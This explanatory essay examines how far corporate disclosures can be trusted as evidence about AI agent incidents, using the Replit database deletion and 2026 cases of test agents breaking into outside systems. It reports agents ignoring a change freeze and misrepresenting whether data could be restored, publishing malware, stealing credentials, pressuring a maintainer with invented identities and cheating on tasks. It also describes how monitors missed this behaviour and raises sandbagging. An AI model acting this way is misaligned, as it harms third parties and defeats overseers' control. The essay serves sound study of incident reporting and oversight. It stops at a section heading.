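# How Reliable Are Corporate Incident Disclosures as Evidence About Agentic AI Failures?

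## What counts as an agent incident and how it reaches the public record

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or changing files, with limited human approval of each step. When an agent damages something, the public usually hears about it from the company that developed the agent or the business that deployed it. Safety researchers use these accounts to learn how agents fail, and lawmakers use them to decide what to regulate. But the companies may lose customers or face lawsuits over what they admit. The value of their accounts as evidence depends on what a reader wants to learn and on which failures become public.

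*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines agents built on large language models by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back and may include checkpoints where a person has to approve. An agent's wrong step takes effect on its own, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions has no such loop, and its wrong answer does harm when somebody acts on it.

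### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by his own account, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr said the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

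When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated text that called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", Fortune (2025) reported. The text also falsely stated that no rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) could restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Replit's social media accounts had not yet mentioned the deletion. The next day its chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted a reply that began "We saw Jason's post". NDTV reported that Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". heise online's *Artificial intelligence* described a blog entry that Replit then published about keeping test databases apart from live ones, but Replit does not appear to have published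 the postmortem.

The case counts as an agent incident, which is an event in which an agent's actions caused harm or unauthorised effects on real systems or people. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only events where the agent's use led to harm, directly or indirectly. Unauthorised effects belong in the definition because damage is sometimes reversible. Lemkin got the data back, but the agent had still done what Lemkin had forbidden.

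A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the agent had run the same command against a disposable test copy, the result would have been a near miss, and Lemkin might have had nothing worth posting. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a broader category, "hazard", for any circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A risky set-up can count as a hazard before anything has gone wrong.

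A disclosure is any account of an incident that a company gives to the public, a regulator or the affected party. Masad's post and SaaStr's article were both disclosures, though the two companies had different reasons for writing. A postmortem is more demanding, because it must explain in writing, after the incident, what happened, why, and what will change. Masad's post dealt mostly with what would change.

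Attribution means naming a cause or a responsible party, and the Replit case attracted several attributions. The agent's output gave panic as the reason for the deletion. Masad pointed to the missing separation between databases and, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr named the shared database as the biggest issue and then asked "Our fault?", because nobody there had imagined that the preview and the live app used the same one. In a press report held by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, a Replit spokesperson advised developers to enforce their own access controls on any outside systems they connect. The AI Incident Database's own entry, *Incident 1152*, has an automated classification that lists the main cause as "AI". These attributions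 can all be partly right, but they lead to different remedies: improving the model, making the defaults safer or having customers take more care.

### Four claims a disclosure can support

A disclosure can support claims about whether an event happened, the order of its steps, why it happened, or how common such events are. Each claim needs its own evidence, but a reader who accepts that the event happened can easily accept the other claims without it.

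One credible witness with some documentation may be enough to establish that an incident occurred, and an admission from a party with a motive to deny it is stronger evidence. Both exist for the Replit deletion, but secondary accounts still got basic facts wrong. NDTV wrote that the agent had deleted an entire code base, when it had deleted a database. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which contains AI-generated text, lists "permanent data loss", although the rollback had prevented it.

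Establishing the order of events requires timestamped logs of the instructions, the agent's outputs and the commands it ran, but the public has Lemkin's posts and screenshots instead. Working from those posts, The Register dated Lemkin's complaint about fake data and fake reports to 18 July, and TechTarget dated it to 17 July. Both put the fabrications before the deletion. The OECD's entry says the agent invented data afterwards to cover up the deletion, and SaaStr's article also describes a later attempt at concealment. The order matters for studying deception because fabrication that began before the deletion looks like a general tendency to produce plausible filler, whereas starting afterwards looks more like a cover-up. Replit's logs could presumably show which came first.

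Claims about what caused an incident require still more evidence. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: system factors (choices in training and design), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and the information available), and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts). Their scheme suggests at least three hypotheses about the Replit incident: that the software around the model let a destructive command run without approval, that the agent had direct access to live data, and that it treated empty query results as a fault that called for action. To test such hypotheses, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. Public databases usually lack the more sensitive material, such as the model's written reasoning.

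The evidence is much better for some of these hypotheses than for others. The shared database almost certainly made the loss possible, because an agent confined to a test copy could not have reached the live records. The only public evidence about why the agent issued the command is the text about panic, which it generated afterward in response to questions, in the same exchanges as its false statement about rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answers. Even a company with full access to its model may not be able to explain the model's behavior. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

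A frequency claim needs a count of incidents, a denominator (the amount of use, in runs, hours or miles) and the capture rate, which is the share of all relevant incidents that the record contains. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes these together. Their argument amounts to an identity:

recorded incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × capture rate

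A rise on the left can come from any of the three terms on the right. Mengesha and colleagues give an example with chatbots and self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. They estimate that conversations in which US users sought help and a chatbot responded badly rose much less, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. They also estimate that all conversations in which users sought such help rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, chiefly that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots, and two entries are a small baseline. Still, the measured change is a sixfold increase, a 1.7-fold increase or a fall of nearly half, depending on the quantity used.

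### Six stages at which a case can be lost

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Detection requires that someone can notice the harm. Attribution, in the narrow sense used here, requires that they recognise it as an AI failure. Recording requires that evidence exists and survives. Disclosure requires that the evidence reaches someone who reports it. Capture requires that the database picks up the report, and scope requires that the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

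Lemkin's case passed through all six easily. The empty database was easy to notice, Lemkin could trace the loss to the agent through its chat window, and screenshots preserved the exchange. He had an audience and no reason to keep quiet. Journalists covered the story in English, and the AI Incident Database collected five of their reports. The event met the database's definition of an incident, which covers both alleged harm and near harm.

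In the following hypothetical case, any one of several events would have kept an agent's error out of the public record. An agent that tidies customer records for an insurer merges some accounts belonging to different people, and nobody notices for months. When a customer complains, staff assume a clerk made a typing error. By the time an engineer suspects the agent, the company has deleted the logs under its normal retention schedule. The insurer corrects the accounts and tells only the customers concerned. One of them talks to a local newspaper, but no contributor to an incident database reads it, and an editor who did might decide that a few merged accounts are too minor to count as harm.

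The chance of reaching the record is a product of conditional probabilities:

capture rate = P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(recorded, if attributed) × P(disclosed, if recorded) × P(captured, if disclosed) × P(in scope, if captured)

Each factor applies only to the cases that passed every earlier stage, so the formula holds exactly even if the stages are not independent. Mengesha and colleagues similarly write that the biases along the route "compound multiplicatively".

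Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents cause 1,000 visible failures, like a wiped database, and 1,000 subtle ones, like the merged accounts. Suppose also that a visible failure passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a subtle one with probability 0.5.

| After this stage | Visible failures left | Subtle failures left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 900 | 500 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Attribution | 810 | 250 | 3.2 to 1 |
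| Recording | 729 | 125 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Disclosure | 656 | 63 | 10 to 1 |
| Capture | 590 | 31 | 19 to 1 |
| Scope | 531 | 16 | 34 to 1 |

In this example, visible failures appear 34 times as often in the record as less visible ones, although both were equally common, no one lied, and no single filter was extreme. Fixing one filter would only partly correct the imbalance. If a law required companies to disclose every failure they had on record, the final counts would be 590 and 31, still a ratio of 19 to 1, because companies would still not disclose failures that nobody had noticed or connected with an agent.

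In principle, a researcher could correct for the losses by dividing each count by its capture rate. But undetected failures leave nothing to count, so a researcher cannot tell from the record alone how many cases were lost at the first stage. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare periods, because a stable bias cancels out when one count is divided by another. This works only if the capture rate stays constant, and a famous case may well change it by prompting journalists and users to look for similar ones.

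Under the same model, a single honest report is weak evidence of how often agents fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people run an agent ten million times in a year and that each failure has the same 1.6% chance of reaching the public record as the subtle failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, there will be 100 failures, and the chance that at least one becomes public is about 79%. If one run in 1,000 fails, there will be 10,000 failures, and at least one is practically certain to become public. Learning that at least one failure became public therefore shifts the odds toward the higher failure rate by a factor of only about 1.3, even though that rate is 100 times the lower one.

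### Kinds of record

Different kinds of records miss cases at different stages. Company postmortems are written by the people with the best access to the logs, who also choose what to publish. Public databases, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the Agent Incident Registry, mostly collect accounts that others have already made public. Confidential reporting lets staff describe errors and near misses to a body that hides their identity and limits the use of their reports for punishment. Compulsory reporting rules require companies to disclose events that meet a legal definition. In an independent investigation, a body whose work the company can neither control nor edit gathers its own evidence, usually about a small number of serious cases. Whistleblowers reveal what their employer has withheld, but their accounts often rely on whatever documents one person could see.

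## How companies find out that an agent has failed

A company cannot disclose a failure it has not noticed. In July and August 2026, several AI developers and one government institute reported that agents under test had acted on the open internet in ways nobody had approved. No monitor built to watch the agent raised the alarm in any of the cases whose discovery is documented.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

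On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. It had started looking only a week earlier, after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had done anything similar, so it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found unauthorised access in six runs. Four of these involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

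All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using.

In the first incident, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one to get further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into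 one company's application. The model stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so its transcripts had been available for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains why nobody had looked earlier. The company's monitoring effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

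Irregular had not noticed either, and did not know that the machines were online. On 27 July Anthropic told the two affected organisations it could reach, and neither had detected the activity. It was still trying to reach the third when it published.

Outsiders noticed the malicious package, but they could not have known that an AI agent had made it. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, used PyPI's public log to show that someone had created the project on 18 July and that the registry had quarantined it within 18 minutes. Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian news report, credits a Viennese security expert with spotting the malware and warning of it, whereas Anthropic had written that PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Both accounts can be right if the expert's warning fed into an automatic process. OSV's *MAL 2026 10779*, an entry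 in a public database of software threats, now lists Anthropic's agent as the package's creator. In terms of the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, the package was detected within minutes but not attributed to the agent until Anthropic read its own logs.

People outside the company can also use these public records to check part of its account. Hakan found 19 downloads through Python's standard installer on 18 July, close to the 15 affected systems that Anthropic reported. An outsider known as Boyd apparently identified the package in early August, before Anthropic released any transcript.

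### What the 141,006 runs can show

The search found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often the models misbehave.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete. It relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the total to seven runs, moved the earliest case back by three months, and showed that 141,006 was not a full count of the runs at risk. The missed transcript contained an obvious warning sign, because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task after accidentally making its target unreachable. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept it going.

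Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic designed the scan after it knew what the four incidents looked like, and the scan would have missed any failure that left no sign of internet access.

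Even if the search found every case, the total number of runs would be the wrong denominator for judging a model's tendencies. Claude could attack an outside system only if the connection was open, and it usually looked for one after the intended route had failed. Anthropic has not said how many runs met both conditions. Hypothetically, six runs would be 0.6% of 1,000 such runs but 6% of 100. The six are also not independent, since four came from the same exercise with the same misleading company name.

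The figure also does not apply to ordinary use. Most users do not ask an agent to attack anything, and for these tests Anthropic switched off the misuse filters that its public products have.

### An attribution that lasted six weeks

In its July account, Anthropic mostly blamed the test set-up rather than the models' own tendencies, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access and that they should capture the flag, so they could "arguably reasonably" take real systems for simulated ones. It added that its models had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown vulnerability. Anthropic also saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and said its newest model had stopped when it found that its target was real.

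The same post contained evidence against this reading. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually identified the target as a real system in its written reasoning, and carried on. A false belief that it was in a simulation cannot explain what it did after that. Anthropic answered that the model had assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic described such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

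The open connection was a cause, because none of the attacks could have happened without it. But like the shared database in the Replit deletion, it does not explain why the agent acted as it did.

By 31 August Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of alignment as well as operational security. On 9 September it withdrew its July explanation. It said it had been trying to disclose quickly and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

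Several experiments had changed its view. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of them.

The researchers also edited the evidence available to the model and replayed the run from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. Only an unambiguous statement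 that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped the upload by its original route. Anthropic acknowledged that because such replays start partway through a transcript, the model may simply be continuing what it had already begun.

The results for Opus 4.7 were more consistent with the July account. In unedited replays, the model acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions might well have prevented that incident.

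Later testing did not support Anthropic's optimism about its newest model. In July, Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents, but cited the one in which this research model backed away as grounds for "cautious optimism". When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed away again in only about 5% of attempts.

The description of the damage also changed. In September Anthropic reported that one of the Opus 4.7 runs had deleted a user's account, which the company had not mentioned in July. The July claim that the incidents occurred has held up completely, and the September post added to the sequence of events more than it corrected it, but the July explanation of the cause was weak. Anthropic's revised explanation is more believable because it goes against the company's interest, though it still rests on experiments that Anthropic designed, ran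 and scored, largely with AI graders. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, but concluded that leaving out some training tasks, including ones that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed, had probably made Mythos 5 worse.

Outsiders can check at least part of the Mythos 5 case against Anthropic's 1,022-page transcript. In July Anthropic promised to release the transcript, lightly redacted, within a week, but it appears to have published it only with the September post.

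### What the METR review has produced

In July Anthropic also said it was talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about an outside review. By 9 September the two had signed an agreement. METR would get wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement's first term was eight weeks and could be extended.

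METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. In the meantime, it has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to mistake for the promised review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much better access for that assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

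The incident review has had one public result so far. In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic discovered the transcripts of the fourth incident while gathering files for METR.

### Meta, Moonshot and the UK AI Security Institute

The public learned of a similar case at Meta from The Information, a technology news site. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Meta said on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and breached another company's systems. It remains unclear how Meta found out or how long that took. A press report like this can establish that an event occurred, particularly once the company has confirmed it, but it gives little information about the sequence of events or their cause.

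Outside researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had used an unintended internet connection to look up answers instead of solving its assigned problem. It looked on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That is closer to cheating on a test than to a break-in, and nobody has reported a victim. TechTarget called it an escape from a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, used similar language about Claude, although Anthropic had described an open connection. A researcher who counts "escapes" from headlines will therefore include models that used an open connection along with those that broke through a barrier.

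The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught its own failure much faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour. Agents had been acting outside the test's limits since 25 July. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

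General network monitoring alerted AISI after detecting traffic through an anonymity service. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. An agent that behaved just as badly over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. Anthropic's figure of one run in 23,500 covers several models and includes many runs that may have offered no opportunity for such actions. AISI's percentage also needs to be interpreted cautiously, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

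AISI was also more careful about assigning causes than Anthropic had been a few days earlier. It said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and it listed its own choices among the contributing factors. Anthropic later studied the same test and judged its model's behaviour to be severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

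| Event | Who detected it | Delay before detection | Who told the public first | Records released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest, about six days for the PyPI package | Anthropic, 30 July | One redacted transcript, apparently in September |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, while gathering files for METR | About seven months | Anthropic, 9 September | Short excerpts |
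| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | The Information, by 5 August | None known |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Outside researchers | Unclear | Outside researchers, August | None known |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's security team | Up to three days | AISI, 4 August (Anthropic's date) or 5 August (TechTarget's) | A technical report, 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons |

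### Failures that leave nothing to notice

Most of these cases involved another organisation's systems or public websites, so outsiders had at least a chance of noticing a problem. They cannot see agents misbehave within a developer's own network. The Decoder reported that a METR study from May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by fabricating results or hiding what they had done. METR could compile these incidents because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it non-public information.

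Better monitoring would help, but Anthropic's own tests show how it can fail. The company tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the old incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the whole case, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. By contrast, the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model had explicitly described the harm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch all these behaviours, but the company built them after the incidents.

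All of those runs contained an attack that a monitor could find. An agent could also fail by deliberately doing worse work than it can. This would not break anything or touch any outside system, and a single poor result would look much like an honest failure at a hard task.

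## Why companies disclose, delay or stay silent

Once a company knows that its agent has done damage, it must decide whether to tell anyone. This is the disclosure stage of the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and the stage where the company's own interests matter most.

Disclosing an incident can harm a company. Lawsuits often follow quickly. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Vendor Mixpanel Face Lawsuit After Data Breach*, a California resident sued OpenAI and the analytics firm Mixpanel on 1 December 2025, after they disclosed a data breach in November. Customers may stop buying an agent that has wiped somebody's database, and regulators may investigate. Bad news also lowers what investors will pay for shares. That mattered to OpenAI in June 2026, when several states subpoenaed it about possible harm to users while it was preparing to go public, according to ABC News's *OpenAI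 hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). A detailed postmortem can also reveal trade secrets about how a company trains and tests its models.

Disclosure also has benefits. A company that speaks first can frame the event before others do, and it may get credit for candour. It can also warn others, as when OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. AI developers also get an unusual benefit, because news that a model broke into another company's servers advertises how capable the model is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, objects that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the Hugging Face attack evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI.

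### A decision rule

Let C be the cost of disclosure and B its benefit. Let q be the chance that the event emerges anyway, and P the extra penalty if the company is then caught concealing it. A company that discloses ends up with B − C. A company that stays silent loses nothing if the secret holds, but loses C + P if it does not, so its expected loss is q(C + P). Disclosure is the better choice when

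B − C > −q(C + P), which rearranges to q > (C − B)/(C + P).

If C is 10, B is 2 and P is 6 (invented numbers), the company should disclose when the event has more than a 50% chance of becoming public anyway.

If an agent causes an outage that customers can see, q is close to 1 and the company should disclose. This holds for any positive B and P, because the right-hand side is then below 1.

Now suppose the agent deletes files on the company's internal network and engineers restore them the same evening. If q is 2%, silence has an expected cost of 0.32, against a net cost of 8 for disclosure. An event that hurt no outsider might be cheaper to admit, but even if C were only 3, q would have to exceed 11% for disclosure to cost less than silence. With C at 10 and q at 2%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 390, or 39 times C.

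The company can also apply the rule separately to each claim it might make. In the outage, customers already know something happened but may have little chance of learning that an agent caused it. The company may therefore announce the outage without mentioning the agent, or dispute the agent's role, as Amazon did after press reports blamed its coding agent for a cloud outage. Outsiders are even less likely to learn how often such events happen, since usually only the company could count them. If companies follow the rule, they will be most forthcoming about whether an event occurred and least forthcoming about how often similar events happen.

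Companies have a reason to delay because they can always disclose an incident later but can't undo a disclosure. If a journalist calls, the incident becomes much more likely to come out anyway, and the company can publish its own account that afternoon. Waiting does it little harm unless customers or courts punish the delay itself.

The rule is a simplification. Companies do not know these quantities precisely, and engineers who want to warn their peers may disagree with the lawyers. Some people also disclose because they think they should, which fits the rule only if a clear conscience counts as part of B.

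### What outsiders should infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments for treating silence as bad news. Suppose ten developers have each had one incident, one at each severity from 1 (mildest) to 10 (worst). Customers know this, but not which developer had which incident. If all ten stay silent, customers assume each developer's incident had the average severity, 5.5. The developers with severities from 1 to 5 therefore gain by disclosing. Once they do, customers know the remaining incidents average 8, so the developers at 6 and 7 disclose too. This raises the average again, and the process continues until only the developer with the worst incident is silent and customers know its severity is 10.

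The argument assumes that disclosure is truthful and free, and that outsiders know every company has something to disclose. In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, dropped the last assumption. If some companies have nothing to report and cannot prove it, outsiders cannot tell them apart from a company that is withholding bad news.

How much a company can hide depends on how likely outsiders think it is to know of an incident. Call that probability p, and suppose severities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Outsiders assign every silent company the average severity of the silent group, counting companies without an incident as zero. A company discloses only if its incident is milder than that average. The cut-off is 100 × (1 − √(1 − p²))/p.

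| Chance that the company has an incident to report | Incidents it discloses |
|---|---|
| 10% | Severity below 5 |
| 50% | Severity below 27 |
| 80% | Severity below 50 |
| 100% | All |

In the 80% row, out of 100 companies, 20 have no incident, 40 disclose mild ones and 40 hide severe ones with an average severity of 75. Counting no incident as zero, the 60 silent companies therefore average 50, which is the cut-off.

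In this model, companies disclose their mildest incidents, and greater suspicion from outsiders leads them to disclose worse ones too. Even when outsiders are 80% sure that there is something to find, companies do not disclose the worse half of incidents.

Dye's version fits AI developers better than the original argument does. Anthropic had transcripts of its earliest incidents for months before it looked at them, and until then an outsider could not have told whether it was unaware of the incidents or concealing them. The model also suggests that companies have an incentive not to search their logs, since a company that never does so can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

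### Evidence from hidden cyberattacks

The best data on this kind of silence are about companies that were hacked. The accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied attacks on publicly traded US companies between 2010 and 2015 (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. An attack counted as withheld only if the company clearly knew about it before the outsiders did.

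| | Share-price fall over three days | Share-price fall over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the company disclosed | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Attacks the company withheld | 1.5% | 3.56% |

The researchers conclude that companies hide their more severe attacks, as Dye's model predicts. They also estimate that managers disclose once investors see a 40% chance that an attack has occurred. A number like this can be derived from the monthly figures. If damage is spread evenly and disclosed attacks cost 0.72% on average, the worst disclosed attack costs about twice that, or 1.44%. At that level of damage, a manager is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so investors must already be marking down silent companies by the same amount. Since a withheld attack costs 3.56% on average, investors must put the probability of an attack at about 1.44/3.56, or 40%.

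The larger falls could be punishment for the concealment rather than a sign of greater damage. The researchers therefore also compared the attacks using the companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. The withheld attacks were more severe on both measures.

A harder objection to answer is that the sample can include a hidden attack only if somebody eventually found it, and severe attacks are probably easier to find. Companies could be hiding attacks of every size, and the discovered ones would still look unusually severe. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can observe the full extent of withholding. They contrast about 300 attacks that public companies disclosed over the period with an estimate by Verizon, a telecommunications company, of more than 20,000 breaches across the whole US private sector. Because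 the Verizon figure also includes private companies, dividing one number by the other would not give the share of attacks that public companies disclosed.

The study also found that companies with more analysts following them were more likely to disclose, as the decision rule would predict if analysts raise q. The researchers think fear of litigation is probably the real reason for silence, because a lawsuit follows disclosure almost automatically. Yet the companies that disclosed were more likely to be in high-tech industries, where the risk of being sued is greater. The threat of litigation can encourage either silence or disclosure, because lawsuits over the attack raise C and lawsuits over its concealment raise P.

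Managers can also profit from discretion over disclosure. In a later study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in cases where companies withheld news of an attack. Where state law clearly required companies to report attacks, managers were less likely to trade on the news before disclosing it.

### Explaining bad results

Even a company that discloses an incident has a reason to choose a flattering cause. Researchers have studied this in annual reports, where companies must discuss both good and bad results. James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) compared letters to shareholders from 1972, a good year for the American economy, and 1974, a bad one. Companies attributed poor results to outside, temporary and uncontrollable causes more often than they did good results. This does not prove dishonesty, because managers may sincerely expect their plans to work and look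 for outside causes when they do not.

Gerald Salancik and James Meindl (1984) studied 18 companies' reports over 18 years and found that companies with unstable results were relatively willing to take the blame. Salancik and Meindl thought these managers wanted to seem in control, since a manager who caused a problem can presumably fix it.

An AI developer has a similar choice about what to blame. Blaming an outside contractor protects the developer's reputation for competence, while blaming its own test set-up admits a mistake that engineers can fix quickly. Blaming the model's tendencies is worse for business, because the model is the product and nobody may know how to fix it. Anthropic's July explanation, which the company later withdrew, was commercially convenient because it blamed the test set-up rather than the model.

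### Duties under securities law

US securities law only partly limits a listed company's freedom to stay silent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2023 that require listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The four days start only when the company itself makes that decision. Amir, Levi and Livne note that immateriality was already the usual reason for not disclosing attacks in the years they studied.

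These rules fit agent incidents badly. They define a cyber incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information, but a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's systems may have suffered no such damage. The event could still be material for other reasons, such as likely lawsuits. But at a very large company, an incident that interests safety researchers can make no visible difference to finances. The rules also apply only to listed companies, so they do not bind companies that have not yet gone public.

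A company that wants to sell shares must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or leaves out a fact that makes it misleading. One way a company can mislead investors is by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+, and did not disclose it. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and the Wall Street Journal revealed both the flaw and the memo that October. Shareholders sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, because its quarterly reports had said that its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let part of the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Google had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, so most of that cost was arguably P rather than C.

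Securities law protects investors, so even full compliance would not give safety researchers a complete list of incidents. Newer AI laws impose separate reporting duties.

### Two disclosures in July 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins nine days apart and under different pressures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent, before OpenAI came forward on 21 July. Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Only OpenAI's responsibility was still unknown to the public. Because the victim was examining its own logs and the FBI had been informed, q was high, and the decision rule would favour disclosure even for a company with no interest in candour.

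Anthropic's case is a better test because the two victims it had reached had noticed nothing. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence. The disclosure therefore counts in Anthropic's favour, though self-interest could also explain it. Once Anthropic had decided to warn the victims, it could no longer rely on secrecy. OpenAI had already received the worst publicity, and Anthropic could present its own incidents as less serious than OpenAI's. The rule cannot distinguish these motives from a sincere wish to be open.

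### The states' case against OpenAI

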